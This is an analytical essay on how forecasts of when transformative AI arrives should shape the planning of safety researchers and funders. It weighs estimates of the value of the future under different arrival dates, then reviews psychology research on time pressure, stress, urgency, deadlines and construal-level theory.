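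Extra money in year five would do little for the second group, because parliaments can't ratify a system that inspectors haven't tested. If the same 12 years of work could be divided freely among people, the group could make up the lost time by hiring a fifth more staff. So the ease of switching is a reason to postpone work that more people could speed up later, but not to delay starting a long series of steps that must happen in order, which may need only a handful of people in its first years.

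It is uncertain how much safety work is serial in this way. In his 2014 essay, Ord compared deep research to a skyscraper, in which builders must finish one storey before they start the next, but he was less sure of this consideration than of any other. He took examples from business to suggest that people needed to start at most a couple of years ahead.

Automated researchers might also shorten each step. Epoch AI has published an argument that limits on parallel research could slow technological growth even after AI has automated research and development, and that tight enough limits would prevent explosive growth. But AI systems may get better at choosing experiments much faster than people do, in which case they would shorten each step as well as add workers. That could help with a chain of theoretical results, though it would help less with the inspection treaty, because governments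 spend much of that time learning to trust one another.

Work aimed at early-arrival scenarios can also do harm. Greenblatt expects the harm to be small if AI arrives late. Another reader of Ord's essay was sceptical, and replied that Anthropic and other companies had used the assumption that AI will arrive soon to justify pushing the technology forward.

### What more time would bring

If AI arrives later, the people trying to make it safe will have more resources. In Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. A donor can add to this growth now by paying to train people who will later train others.

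Funding can also shrink. Some years ago, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that effective altruist funding was growing by roughly 37 per cent a year, and listed the FTX Foundation among the funders playing a crucial role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, collapsed in November 2022. Even with such fast growth, the Center had concluded that funders should probably spend more immediately.

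Understanding also grows over time. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were scrapping nuclear bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find ideas like this only after years of work on a problem, and complains that many who dismiss a verifiable agreement on AI have thought about it for less than a day.

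Delaney adds that many people in the field are still junior. A 25-year-old policy analyst has little influence over what happens in 2028 but may run a department by 2042. The political climate may also become more favourable, particularly if the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules.

Even if the safety field grows and gets more money, it could later have less influence over the most important AI systems. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and Taylor and MacAskill expect that access to shrink if governments take over the projects or if China moves ahead.

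### Taylor and MacAskill's estimate

Taylor and MacAskill also tried to put numbers on a consideration that they thought others had neglected, which is how good the future would be if people did prevent a takeover. They compared three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each one is. They divided the good that people can do into takeover impact and trajectory impact:

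- Takeover impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without a takeover
- Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × probability of avoiding a takeover

The usual arguments for giving early scenarios extra weight are only about how much the probability of takeover can be reduced. But preventing a takeover does less good if a handful of people then seize power. To compare the impact of reducing takeover risk across arrival dates, Taylor and MacAskill needed to estimate how valuable the future would be without a takeover for each date.

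They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that reaching one requires four things to go right. They each guessed the probability of each thing, given no takeover and that the things above it in the table had gone right. They set a fifth factor, for whatever else might matter, to 1 for every date.

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
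|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
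| **Value of the future (published product)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's figure for 2027, for example, is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Her factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 she published, but 2045 ranks last with either figure.

Both authors rate 2035 highest. If AI automates its own research by 2027, they expect very fast progress afterwards, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 per cent for 2027 and 10 per cent for 2035. By 2045 the larger worry is that China gains a decisive advantage. Taylor puts the chance of that at 10 per cent for 2027 and 50 per cent for 2045, and both authors think extreme concentration of power would be much more likely under Chinese dominance. A reader who sees less difference between the two governments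 would give 2045 a higher value.

A longer wait also leaves more years for other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this against the extra time for alignment research. Superintelligent AI could reduce most other risks, so delaying it tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. The effect is small in Taylor and MacAskill's table, at two or three percentage points between 2027 and 2045.

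If work aimed at 2027 reduces takeover risk by *a* in the 2027 scenario and work aimed at 2035 reduces it by *b* in the 2035 scenario, the two are worth the same when 0.21*a* = 0.27*b*, or *a* = 1.29*b*. The earlier work must therefore cut takeover risk by 29 per cent more to be worth as much. With MacAskill's figures, it must cut the risk by 54 per cent more. His values are far lower than Taylor's throughout, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between the values for the two dates.

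The ratios are much less reliable than they look. Most of the lead for 2035 comes from the last two factors, which concern people's values and how well they reflect and bargain. Without those factors, 2035 leads 2027 by only 4 per cent on Taylor's figures and 6 per cent on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for both factors "illegible guesses". If she lowered her 2035 numbers from 65 to 55 per cent and from 55 to 50 per cent, the lead would almost disappear.

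MacAskill and Taylor likewise warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario on top. They initially thought the future would probably be best if AI came late, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but they became much less sure once they thought about China. Their two sets of figures are not independent, since MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his. They think the main lesson is the conceptual point that anyone comparing scenarios has to count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

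### Different dates for different people

Taylor and MacAskill reach different conclusions for different kinds of work. They think researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should probably focus on the early scenario, because it has more risk to reduce, fewer other people will be reducing it, and skilled people will be scarcer than money. They find it plausible that such people can beat the 29 to 54 per cent threshold. But they wrote in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. As of December 2026, only about a year remains, so researchers have to consider what they can still finish in that time.

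For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027 would be hard, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If AI arrives later and then improves more slowly, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research while still under human control.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future beyond avoiding a takeover focus on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045. They expect a takeover is more likely to be avoided if AI arrives later, which makes it more likely that there will be a future for this work to improve. They can't tell whether the possible improvements would be larger or smaller by then. Greenblatt finds this the most sympathetic objection to his own view, but he doubts that a large share of people should do this work or that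 its leverage is higher if AI comes late. He describes himself as very uncertain.

Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early scenarios a bit stronger overall. He suggests planning around roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one sees a 30 per cent chance of arrival. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, that would have been only a year or two before the median. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI developers and officials in key posts should focus on earlier dates than this, and school pupils on later ones, even if they all hold the same forecast.

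So a person who concludes that she should work on short timelines just because she thinks timelines are short has left out most of the calculation. For example, a researcher and a funder might both give the 2027 scenario a 50 per cent chance and the 2035 scenario 35 per cent, and both accept Taylor's values of 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. The researcher can reduce takeover risk by 1.5 units if AI arrives in 2027 and by 1 unit if it arrives in 2035. Her work scores 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.16 for 2027 and 0.35 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.09 for 2035, so she should aim at 2027. The funder can't spend much of her money well in a year and would achieve only 0.4 units by 2027, against 1 by 2035. Her scores are 0.04 and 0.09, so she should aim at 2035.

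Suppose that news like METR's November assessment leads both to put 65 per cent on 2027 and 20 per cent on 2035. The researcher was already aiming at 2027 and has no reason to change. The funder should switch to 2027 once she thinks it is more than about 3.2 times as likely as 2035, and her new forecast just passes that point. If she could achieve only 0.3 units by 2027 instead of 0.4, the same forecast would not justify switching.

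## What do time pressure and felt urgency do to judgement?

The funder choosing between 2027 and 2035 has to estimate several quantities and combine them correctly. The calculations so far assume that she does this equally well whatever she believes about the date. But someone who thinks she has one year left may read fewer proposals, settle for the first good one, or misjudge a probability she would have got right if she had felt less rushed.

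Psychologists have mostly studied hurried decisions by giving people seconds or minutes to answer. A person who believes AI timelines are short usually has weeks or months to decide but feels rushed anyway. The experiments are still informative about her, as long as we distinguish time pressure, which is an actual limit on time, from felt urgency.

### How people save time

In a common model of quick choices, people gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead, then pick it. People in a hurry settle for a smaller lead, so they answer sooner but make more mistakes, because a small lead is more likely to be due to chance. This can be sensible, since people who decide faster and less accurately can still earn rewards at an efficient rate, as *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* points out.

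Suppose a grant officer has ten hours and a large pile of similar proposals. If she spends an hour on each, she judges 80 per cent correctly, so she gets eight right and two wrong. If she spends half an hour on each, she judges only 70 per cent correctly, but she gets 14 right and six wrong. Hurrying does more good overall as long as the harm from each mistake is less than 1.5 times the benefit of each correct judgement. That may well be true of small grants. But if she is deciding whether a company should release a model that might help someone build a weapon, a mistake does far more harm, and she has no pile of similar decisions to get through.

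Settling for a smaller lead also gives a person's initial inclination more influence. In the *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement* experiments, people chose between abstract images after seeing an unrelated cue, such as a face or food. The cue swayed their choices when they had a deadline, but had no significant effect when they could take as long as they liked. By the same logic, a hurried reviewer would rely more on her first impression of a research plan.

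People can also go through the same steps faster, and mild pressure may do little harm to their performance. In *Ubiquitous Working*, time pressure made participants faster at calculation and lowered their average accuracy score from 18.6 to 17.2. It had no significant effect on the other measures of decision-making and concentration.

Under stronger pressure, people look at less information or switch to a simpler rule that needs less of it. For example, a funder who normally compares projects on their likely effect, staff and cost might just back the people she already knows. Eye-tracking in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* showed that hurried participants searched less and tended to look at information that fit the gist of the problem's wording. The wording then had more effect on their choices, so they became more cautious when it described the outcomes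 as gains and took more risks when it described them as losses.

*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) identified six strategies that managers use to adapt to time pressure. Some managers saw the pressure as a hindrance that made their decisions worse, while others saw it as a challenge that improved their decisions. These are managers' opinions of their own work, so they don't establish how time pressure affected the quality of their decisions.

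### Risk-taking and plain error

Someone who accepts a bad bet in a hurry may have become keener on risk, or she may have misjudged the bet. Researchers can tell these apart by offering good bets as well as bad ones. *Under Pressure* did this with 14 participants:

| Type of bet | Accepted under low urgency | Accepted under high urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Loses money on average | 13% | 17% |
| Breaks even on average | 39% | 37% |
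| Makes money on average | 76% | 68% |

People accepted more of the bad bets and fewer of the good ones. A change in their appetite for risk would have moved all three figures in the same direction.

We can measure the two effects by converting each acceptance rate *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The distance between good and bad bets on this scale measures how strongly people responded to a bet's value, and the midpoint measures how willing they were to bet in general. Under high urgency, the distance fell 23 per cent, from 3.05 to 2.34, while the midpoint moved only from −0.37 to −0.42. There were too few participants for the exact figures to mean much, but the pattern is what we would expect if urgency made choices noisier without changing what people wanted.

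This kind of error can mislead researchers. If an experiment offers mostly good bets, noisier choices look like caution, because participants turn down bets they would otherwise have accepted. The same noise looks like recklessness when most of the bets are bad.

That may be one reason why the results of experiments on time pressure and risk conflict so much. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 82 of the effects (38.5 per cent) and reduced it in 131 (61.5 per cent). In these figures, a tiny shift counts as much as a large one.

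Belli and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that could explain the disagreement:

| Feature of the experiment | Less risk-taking | More risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| How certain the time limit was | Ambiguous | Objective |
| How the researchers set the limit | Relative | Absolute |
| How people learned about the risk | From a description | From experience |
| How the researchers worded the outcome | As a loss | As a gain |
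| What the researchers measured | A choice between options | A general attitude to risk |

A forecast of AI's arrival resembles an ambiguous time limit, since nobody knows exactly when time will run out. People also learn about the danger from descriptions, usually of what humanity could lose. For all three reasons, the results of Belli and colleagues suggest that a short forecast should lead to less risk-taking than a stopwatch does. They don't show that an ambiguous limit makes people more cautious than no limit.

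The evidence about losses is also inconsistent. Belli and colleagues found that people took fewer risks under time pressure when the outcome was a loss, but hurried people in the eye-tracking experiment took more risks to avoid one. The meta-analysis covers far more people, but its average could hide situations where the opposite happens.

Even if short timelines make people more cautious, we can't predict from this what they will choose, because they may disagree about which option is risky. An official may think it is safer to delay a powerful model until someone has tested it. A company executive who fears that a rival will get there first may think delay is riskier. If both become less willing to take risks, the official will favour delay more strongly and the executive will be more opposed to it.

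### Stress and running out of time

A forecast of imminent danger can be frightening, and fear might affect judgement even when there is plenty of time. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski studied the effect of stress on problems with right and wrong answers, so they could judge participants' decisions without guessing their goals. They tested 42 people on two separate days. On one day, participants had to give a speech about their dream job to two unresponsive "experts" in lab coats, then count down from 2047 in steps of 17. On the other, they did easier versions of both tasks with nobody watching.

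Each time, they then attempted 72 packing problems, with up to 40 seconds for each. In one problem, participants saw eight items with different weights and values and had to decide whether any selection weighing at most 80 kilograms was worth at least $158. One such selection is the items weighing 7, 8, 9, 21 and 30 kilograms, which total 75 kilograms and are worth $165. But there are 256 possible selections, and participants couldn't move or mark anything on the screen.

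Stress alone made little difference. The main analysis covered the 27 people whose levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, clearly rose after the speech. Across all the problems, a one-standard-deviation increase in cortisol was associated with a drop in accuracy of only 1.7 percentage points. When people answered before their time was up, Doroc and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy.

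Participants used the full 40 seconds on 36 per cent of the problems. On these, they were 5.7 points less accurate in the stressful session than in the calm one, and nearly all of the drop was on problems that had a solution. On those problems, stressed participants got only 57 per cent right when time ran out, 25 points lower than when it didn't. Guessing would have scored 50. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the fall as 83 to 57 per cent. In the calm session, accuracy also fell by about seven points when time ran out, which leaves 18 points for the combination of stress and running out of time.

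The stressed participants answered "no" more often when time ran out. They had not found a selection that worked and apparently concluded that none existed. This raised their accuracy on problems with no solution by seven points relative to the calm session. A safety team could make the same mistake if it spent an anxious week looking for a plan that would work by 2028, found none, and decided that no such plan exists.

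The researchers separated out these problems only after noticing a pattern in the data. They also gave everyone the same 40 seconds, so they didn't choose who would run out of time or when. People tend to run out of time on the problems they find hardest, which could account for some of the drop. In January 2026 Doroc wrote that experiments to replicate the result were under way.

In the eye-tracking data, stressed participants who ran out of time looked at slightly more of the items and seemed to spend less time on each look, but only the first difference held up in a fuller analysis. If it is real, these participants spread their attention more thinly, which complicates the idea that people under pressure look at less.

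Time pressure did more obvious harm in a medical experiment. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues asked 109 medical students, doctors and nurses 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient could use nicotine replacement just after a heart attack. Participants answered first from memory, then again using a system for searching medical papers, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes for each search.

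| How rushed participants said they were | Correct from memory | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 31% | 41% |
| Somewhat | 35% | 55% |
| Little or not at all | 36% | 65% |

People who felt very rushed gained much less from searching for evidence. They were also more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a quick search sometimes left them worse off than not searching.

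Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned time limits at random, but the table groups answers by how rushed people said they had been. A hard question can make someone feel rushed and also lead them to the wrong answer. Before searching, participants scored about five points worse from memory on the questions in the top row, so those questions may well have been harder. That difficulty probably also explains some of the 24-point gap after searching.

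Other experiments have found no clear effect of stress on decisions. In *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) used a group version of the speech and arithmetic test in a study of 192 students in Tokyo. They found no significant effect on reasoning, strategic thinking, attitudes to risk, generosity or cooperation. A more detailed analysis suggested that stress made men less risk-averse, but an earlier experiment they cite found the opposite. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) also found no effect in 120 people who chose between gambles, some of them after a stress test that used painful cold.

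Claims that time pressure makes people less honest or more cooperative have fared little better. Two small experiments had suggested that people cheat more under time pressure, but *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated one of them with 428 participants and found no increase. Several laboratories also tried to reproduce a well-known finding that people who decide quickly cooperate more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* reports that about 65 per cent of participants failed to keep to the time limits. Whether the finding held up depended on whether the researchers counted those people.

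Laboratory stress also differs from fear of AI in how it relates to the decision being made. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, argues that findings on threat are mixed partly because most experiments use threats unrelated to the decision. For example, having to give a speech in front of strangers distracts people from a packing problem. A researcher who is afraid of AI is making decisions about the thing she fears, so her fear might make her concentrate harder on it or make parts of it painful to think about.

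### Feeling rushed when there is time

Most of these experiments put people under a real time limit, so they can't isolate the effect of felt urgency. Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, varied the time limit and the feeling of urgency separately. They analysed data from 226 Americans who planned and traced routes on online maps and earned a small bonus for each one they finished. Some people had 35 minutes for the whole task and others had 25. Everyone also faced occasional waits, which averaged ten seconds for some and 50 for others. Before each map, participants saw a randomly chosen message, either "not urgent" or "urgent, hurry up!!!", and a stopwatch ran during the maps marked urgent.

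People with less time, or with longer waits, finished about 12 fewer routes (the overall average was 30). But they didn't feel significantly more rushed or stressed, and they spent about as long planning each route. The urgent messages did make people feel rushed, raised their stress by about nine points on a 100-point scale and cut their planning time by 12 per cent. People also traced their routes faster, but the routes weren't any longer than the ones people drew when they weren't hurrying.

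Plonski and colleagues found a small benefit of urgency when they held stress constant, with people drawing slightly shorter routes on the urgent maps. Higher stress was associated with longer routes, but participants rated their stress after finishing each map, so drawing a long route may have caused the stress.

People told to hurry became faster and more stressed, and their work was no worse. This counts in favour of urgency, though haste could do little harm in this task. Each map showed everything participants needed, they usually planned for only about ten seconds, and those who planned for longer didn't draw shorter routes. But a funder who cuts two months of planning by 12 per cent loses a week, in which she might have phoned a referee and learned that the project had already failed elsewhere.

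The comparison between real time limits and messages was also uneven. Each participant saw both messages and could compare them, but had only one time limit. This may have made the messages' effect look larger than it was.

Urgency may do more harm by changing what people work on. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose between a task that would soon expire and one that was worth more. Participants tended to choose the urgent task even after the researchers controlled for good reasons to do so, such as the task being easier or bringing a reward sooner. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy. It was weaker when the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs as they chose.

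For example, a safety researcher may spend Thursday on an abstract for a minor workshop because the deadline is Friday, and put off an experiment that matters far more but has no due date. Believing that timelines are short could make this worse if it leaves her feeling busy all the time. It could also help by giving the experiment a deadline. The effect depends on which of her tasks the belief makes urgent.

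People may hurry even when they have no reason to. *Task completion without commitment* reports an experiment in which participants strongly tended to finish tasks straight away, even when waiting would have meant less work. People with this tendency could start too early without believing that AI timelines are short, but that belief would give them an excuse.

Research on scarcity suggests another way felt urgency could do harm. Antonoplis and Chen cite experiments in which people who were short of time or money borrowed too much from their own future. A team that is short of time might skip the documentation for a safety test this month, then lose two weeks next month because nobody can rerun it. They also cite evidence that people prefer their favourite product more strongly when few of each product are left, because scarcity feels threatening. If a shortage of time has the same effect,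 a funder with short timelines may put too much into the research agenda she already liked best. Both ideas are tentative, since other researchers have failed to reproduce some scarcity findings, and running out of a product may feel different from running out of time.

### Deadlines and putting things off

An early date might help people who would otherwise keep postponing important work. Knowles and Servátka, in *Deadlines and procrastination*, call deadlines a powerful tool if they leave enough time for the task but not too much. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022), in *Procrastination and the non‐monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, invited people to complete an online survey that would raise money for charity, with a deadline of a week, a deadline of a month or no deadline. The response was lowest with a deadline of a month, which seemed to make people feel they could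 put the survey off. It was highest with no deadline, perhaps because people then had no date to put it off until.

A distant deadline can also make a task look harder than it is. In other experiments Ercolano describes, people with more time to plan for retirement or organise a party expected the task to be harder, and set aside more time and money for it. The researchers argue that this can lead people to delay or give up. The effect was weaker when the task was well defined or people had done it before.

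If forecasts work like these deadlines, a company that expects transformative AI in 2045 may keep postponing a security upgrade it needs whenever AI arrives, but would start it immediately if it expected AI in 2028.

Deadlines are less reliable at making the work itself better. In a 2002 experiment, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid people to find mistakes in three texts over three weeks, and those with evenly spaced deadlines did best. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 people. This time, evenly spaced deadlines led people to do the work earlier but had no significant effect on how many mistakes they found, how late they were or how much they earned. People with these deadlines handed in the largest share of texts, 52 per cent, but the difference between the groups could easily have been chance.

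Hyndman and Bisin also describe two experiments in which deadlines did harm. In one, people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded when they could choose their own hours, but about 40 per cent did when they also had to meet weekly targets. In the other, participants with strict deadlines left the work until late, found it harder than they had expected and failed to finish. A deadline takes away the chance to do a task later under better conditions, and losing that chance can do more harm than the procrastination the deadline prevents.

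A forecast is also less definite than any of these deadlines. A researcher faces no daily fine for working past her median date, and that date changes, as Kokotajlo's did several times in two years. Someone who relies on a forecast for motivation may slow down whenever the predicted date moves later.

### From minutes to months

The findings about strict time limits are the least relevant to a decision that takes three months. Participants in the clinical experiment had to stop searching after a few minutes, whether or not they had found what they needed. Someone with three months can keep looking, ask a colleague, or change her mind the next morning.

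But people make long decisions in short steps. A funder may take three months to choose a research programme and still have only an afternoon to read each proposal. If believing in short timelines leads her to run three programmes instead of one, she has a third of the time for each, and her felt urgency has created real time pressure. The clinical experiment, in which accuracy fell, is then a more useful guide than the route-planning one, in which hurry did no harm.

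The stress experiments also cover a very short period. Cortisol stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after a stressful event, whereas someone with short timelines may worry about AI for years. The experiments can't show whether that person would get used to the worry or the strain would build up.

Research on students before their exams covers a more realistic length of time. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?* found that students' motivation to study declined as exams approached, even as they kept working. They seemed to be driven largely by a wish to avoid doing badly. People in AI safety may likewise get more done as an expected date approaches while caring less about the work. Unlike students, they don't know when the date is and can't count on having time to rest afterwards.

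Most participants in these experiments were also new to the task, and experience might protect people from some of the effects. Experience did reduce the tendency to overestimate a task with a distant deadline. But in the clinical experiment, a group of only 24 doctors and nurses showed much the same pattern as students.

A preference for urgent tasks is more likely to carry over to longer periods, because it doesn't depend on having only seconds to choose. It may even matter more there than in a laboratory, where a participant who picks the wrong task loses only a small payment. A researcher who spends an hour of each working day on urgent but unimportant tasks loses about 230 hours a year, or almost six weeks of full-time work. She may not notice, because she loses only an hour a day and finishes a task in that time.

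## Does hearing that an event is near change how people think about it?

Believing that AI is near might change a researcher's plans even if she never feels rushed, because she might start to think about different things. Greenblatt relied on a similar idea when he argued that one reason to focus on early scenarios is that people think more clearly about near events.

Construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s, is the best-known psychological account of such a change. According to the theory, people think about distant events more abstractly and near events more concretely. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a friend's wedding in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks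 about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

The theory has four kinds of distance: an event can be far away in time, far away in space, involve people unlike oneself, or be unlikely to happen. According to the theory, people think about distant events in general terms because an event's general features change less over distance than its details do. A wedding next year will almost certainly celebrate a couple, but a guest may end up in a different hotel, so there is little point in planning her route yet.

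### Two predictions about short timelines

If the theory is right, believing that AI is near should make people think more about how to do things and less about why. It should also change how they compare options. *More Expensive, More Attractive?*, a study of gifts, describes earlier research on choices such as going to a restaurant. When the meal was soon rather than far in the future, its appeal depended less on the quality of the food and more on how easy the restaurant was to reach. Psychologists call these considerations desirability and feasibility.

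The first prediction is encouraging for safety decisions. A company that expects transformative AI in 2040 may adopt the aim of keeping its systems under human control without planning how to do it. If it expects transformative AI in 2028, someone may ask who can shut a system down at night or on a weekend, and whether that person has the access to do so.

The second prediction follows from the same premise and is worrying. A team absorbed in practical steps may perfect a test for deception without asking whether the result would lead anyone to delay a release. It may also stop considering whether a different kind of project would serve its aims better.

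Suppose an official scores two projects out of ten. An inspection treaty gets 9 for desirability and 3 for feasibility, and a checklist for company laboratories gets 4 and 7. If she gives desirability a weight of *w* and feasibility a weight of 1 − *w*, the treaty scores 3 + 6*w* and the checklist scores 7 − 3*w*, so the treaty wins when *w* is above 4/9. At a weight of 0.6 she should choose the treaty, but if a forecast of short timelines lowers that weight to 0.4, she will switch to the checklist.

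She may also have a good reason to switch. A treaty that needs 12 years is less feasible if AI arrives in two, so she should lower its feasibility score. The theory also predicts that she would give feasibility more weight even if both projects took a month, and only that change would be a distortion.

News like METR's November assessment makes advanced AI seem both nearer and more likely. The theory implies that each change should make people think more concretely.

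### Locking a door tomorrow or next year

Researchers usually test the theory with a questionnaire that lists everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", people choose between "putting a key in the lock", which is concrete, and "securing the house", which is abstract. In their 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year. The people thinking about next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The effect size was *d* = 0.92, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

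Hundreds of experiments followed, and a 2015 meta-analysis put the average effect of distance in time at about 0.5 standard deviations. But most of the experiments were small. With 16 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.72 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly print significant results, the small experiments they publish will show large effects even when the true effect is tiny. One experiment with 897 people found a small effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and its author never published it.

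Calderon and colleagues repeated the 1998 experiment with 2,941 people. They also tested the other three kinds of distance. In total, the experiments had 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions.

| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version | *d* in the new study | *d* in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | Moving to a flat just outside one's own city | Moving to a flat near a distant city | 0.04 | 0.55 |
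| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping one who has a 5% chance | 0.03 | No suitable original |
| Social | Someone similar doing things | Someone very different doing them | −0.27 | No suitable original |

On average, people thinking about tomorrow chose 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people thinking about next year chose 9.41. Dividing the difference of 0.32 by a standard deviation of about 4 gives an effect size of 0.08. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one thinking about next year would have the more abstract score about 52 per cent of the time. With no effect it would be 50 per cent, and with an effect size of 0.92 it would be 74 per cent.

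The effects of space and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero, and the social effect was the opposite of the one predicted. The questionnaire caused that reversal, because its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones ("showing friendliness" rather than "saying hello"), and people chose the nicer descriptions for someone like themselves. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the social effect fell to almost nothing and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

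A separate project randomly sampled 20 published studies of construal level theory and repeated each with two and a half times as many people as the original, 6,513 in all. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, according to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), the summary of a talk to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The average correlation was below 0.1, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2 at most.

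### Whether the new tests were fair

Defenders of the theory have replied. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticises the multilab study for including many inattentive people and people not reading in their native language, for poor translations, and for creating distance in weak or confusing ways. It reports an effect of time in both a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also discusses the study's design and measurement, but focuses more on how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates.

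Some of these criticisms matter less than they seem. In the experiment on time, 21.5 per cent of participants later failed to identify the date they had been told to imagine. The estimate was still 0.08 without them, though with the smaller sample it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Calderon and colleagues also found no sign that the effects varied by country or language.

The complaint that the multilab study created only a weak sense of distance is harder to dismiss, because its participants just read the words "tomorrow" or "next year". In Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood's *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, 485 Californian students picked the right date on a calendar, then spent a minute imagining their lives on that day. Those who imagined a day one year away chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined the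 next day, an effect size of 0.28. The researchers had set out their analysis in advance, so this result deserves more trust than most of the older ones.

The two results are closer than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from almost zero to 0.16 in the multilab study and from 0.10 to 0.46 in the Californian one, so an effect of 0.10 to 0.16 fits both. The theory may well describe a real effect of time, but even the Californian estimate is less than a third of the original, and an effect that small is too weak to predict how a particular person will think after hearing a forecast.

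It is also unclear how an experiment comparing tomorrow with next year applies to AI. When a forecaster moves her median from 2035 to 2028, the event goes from nine years away to two. That change is larger than the one in the experiment if people count in years, but much smaller if they count in proportions, because nine years is only 4.5 times as long as two, while a year is 365 times as long as a day. And at two years away, she may still think of AI the way the guest thinks of next year's wedding.

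### From descriptions to decisions

Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly, as when someone describes locking a door as "securing the house". Describing an action this way isn't making a decision, and they deliberately did not study how distance affects behaviour. Earlier experiments had reported such effects. For example, distance in time seemed to change how well people expected to perform a task and how many hours they were willing to volunteer.

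According to the theory, distance changes behaviour by changing how abstractly people think. In a simple linear model, this indirect effect is the effect of distance on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on behaviour. Suppose that thinking one standard deviation more abstractly shifted a funder's choices by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. A year's distance would then shift her choices by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations under the multilab estimate, or 0.14 under the Californian estimate.

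So if distance does have large effects on behaviour, they probably have another cause. For example, a person may volunteer more hours for next year because her diary is still empty. The reported effects may also be exaggerated, since they come from the same kind of small experiment. One well-known finding was that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant. Other researchers then found the opposite, and *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four much larger experiments that found no systematic effect of distance in time.

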